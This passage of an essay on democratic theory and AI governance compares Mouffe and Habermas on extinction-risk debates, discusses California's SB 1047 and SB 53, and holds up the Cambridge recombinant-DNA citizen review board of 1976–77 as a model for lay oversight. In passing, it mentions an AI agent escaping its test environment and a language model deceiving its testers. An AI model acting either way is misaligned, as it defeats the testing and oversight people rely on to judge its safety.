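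On this view, the four tests give too much weight to reasons and too little to whether opponents can still treat each other as legitimate. Mouffe has warned that when politics becomes a contest between good and evil, people start to see their opponents as enemies to destroy rather than adversaries to fight. Arguments over extinction easily become such contests, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everybody has trouble seeing its executives as people with a different but respectable view. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto has the same fault on the opposing side, since he calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

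Ferree and colleagues describe the problem from their research on abortion. Theories like Habermas's ask participants to respect one another, which assumes they agree on who belongs to the same moral community. People who consider an abortion doctor a murderer do not agree on this. Ferree and colleagues also mention a rule that Mouffe might accept, from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge: the losers of a decision have a particular duty to keep stating the alternative. After the veto, SB 1047's supporters came back with SB 53, which left out the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under Mansbridge's rule, somebody should have kept arguing for the ban, even when it had no chance of passing.

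Mouffe is less helpful where the dispute is about facts. Whether an AI agent escaped its test environment doesn't depend on who wins a struggle, and neither does the chance that a more capable agent would do more harm. Habermas can explain why an independent investigator's report ought to change anyone's mind, but Mouffe's theory has trouble doing so because it treats every agreement as a victory for one side. Her account is stronger on who should bear the burden of a pause and who should own what the companies build, because people may understand each other perfectly on these questions and still want different things.

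### Can lay people define a risk they have never met?

Defenders of expert-led campaigning can object that the second test asks too much, since no assembly of citizens would have come up with the idea that a language model might deceive its testers. Ferree and colleagues describe a long tradition of thinkers, including the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who want citizens to choose between competing teams of leaders and otherwise stay out of policy. On this view, experts, preferably with no stake in the outcome, should have a strong part in defining issues before decisions are due. Its supporters argue that asking everyone to take part encourages slogans and oversimplifies problems that need skill.

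Habermas accepts more limits on public participation than his critics tend to notice. Bohman lists those built into his theory, which include unequal competence and expertise, the resources needed to gather information and make decisions, and the scarcity of public attention. Habermas would let officials decide routine matters with little public discussion, but he wants a wider public involved when important questions about norms are at stake. His standard allows experts to identify a risk first, as long as lay people can question the experts' account of it and decide what should follow.

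This happened with genetic engineering, one of the issues on his list. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, theirs worked. The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded safety rules. The scientists kept largely to laboratory safety, and few people from outside the field had any say.

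Then Harvard planned a laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, after heated public hearings, the city council temporarily halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did such research. They spent months questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under the federal rules with extra safeguards, including a city committee to oversee it, and in February the council wrote their recommendations into law.

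Cambridge did very well on the four tests. Scientists had identified the risk, but residents examined their account, added conditions and sent the result to an elected body that could bind Harvard. They did this without having to become biologists. They also allowed the research, though opponents of public involvement might have predicted otherwise.

Frontier AI would be harder for such a board. The Cambridge residents could hear from well-informed biologists who disagreed with each other and did not need Harvard's private data, whereas AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. The council also had authority over a laboratory within the city limits, while a pause that applied only in San Francisco would move the work elsewhere. The hardest difference is in testing the danger. Harvard's neighbours were worried about an escaped microbe, and biologists could test how well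 a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether AI would end the world, so a lay board would have to judge forecasts on which experts disagree widely. It could still decide how much expert disagreement should stop a company from going ahead.
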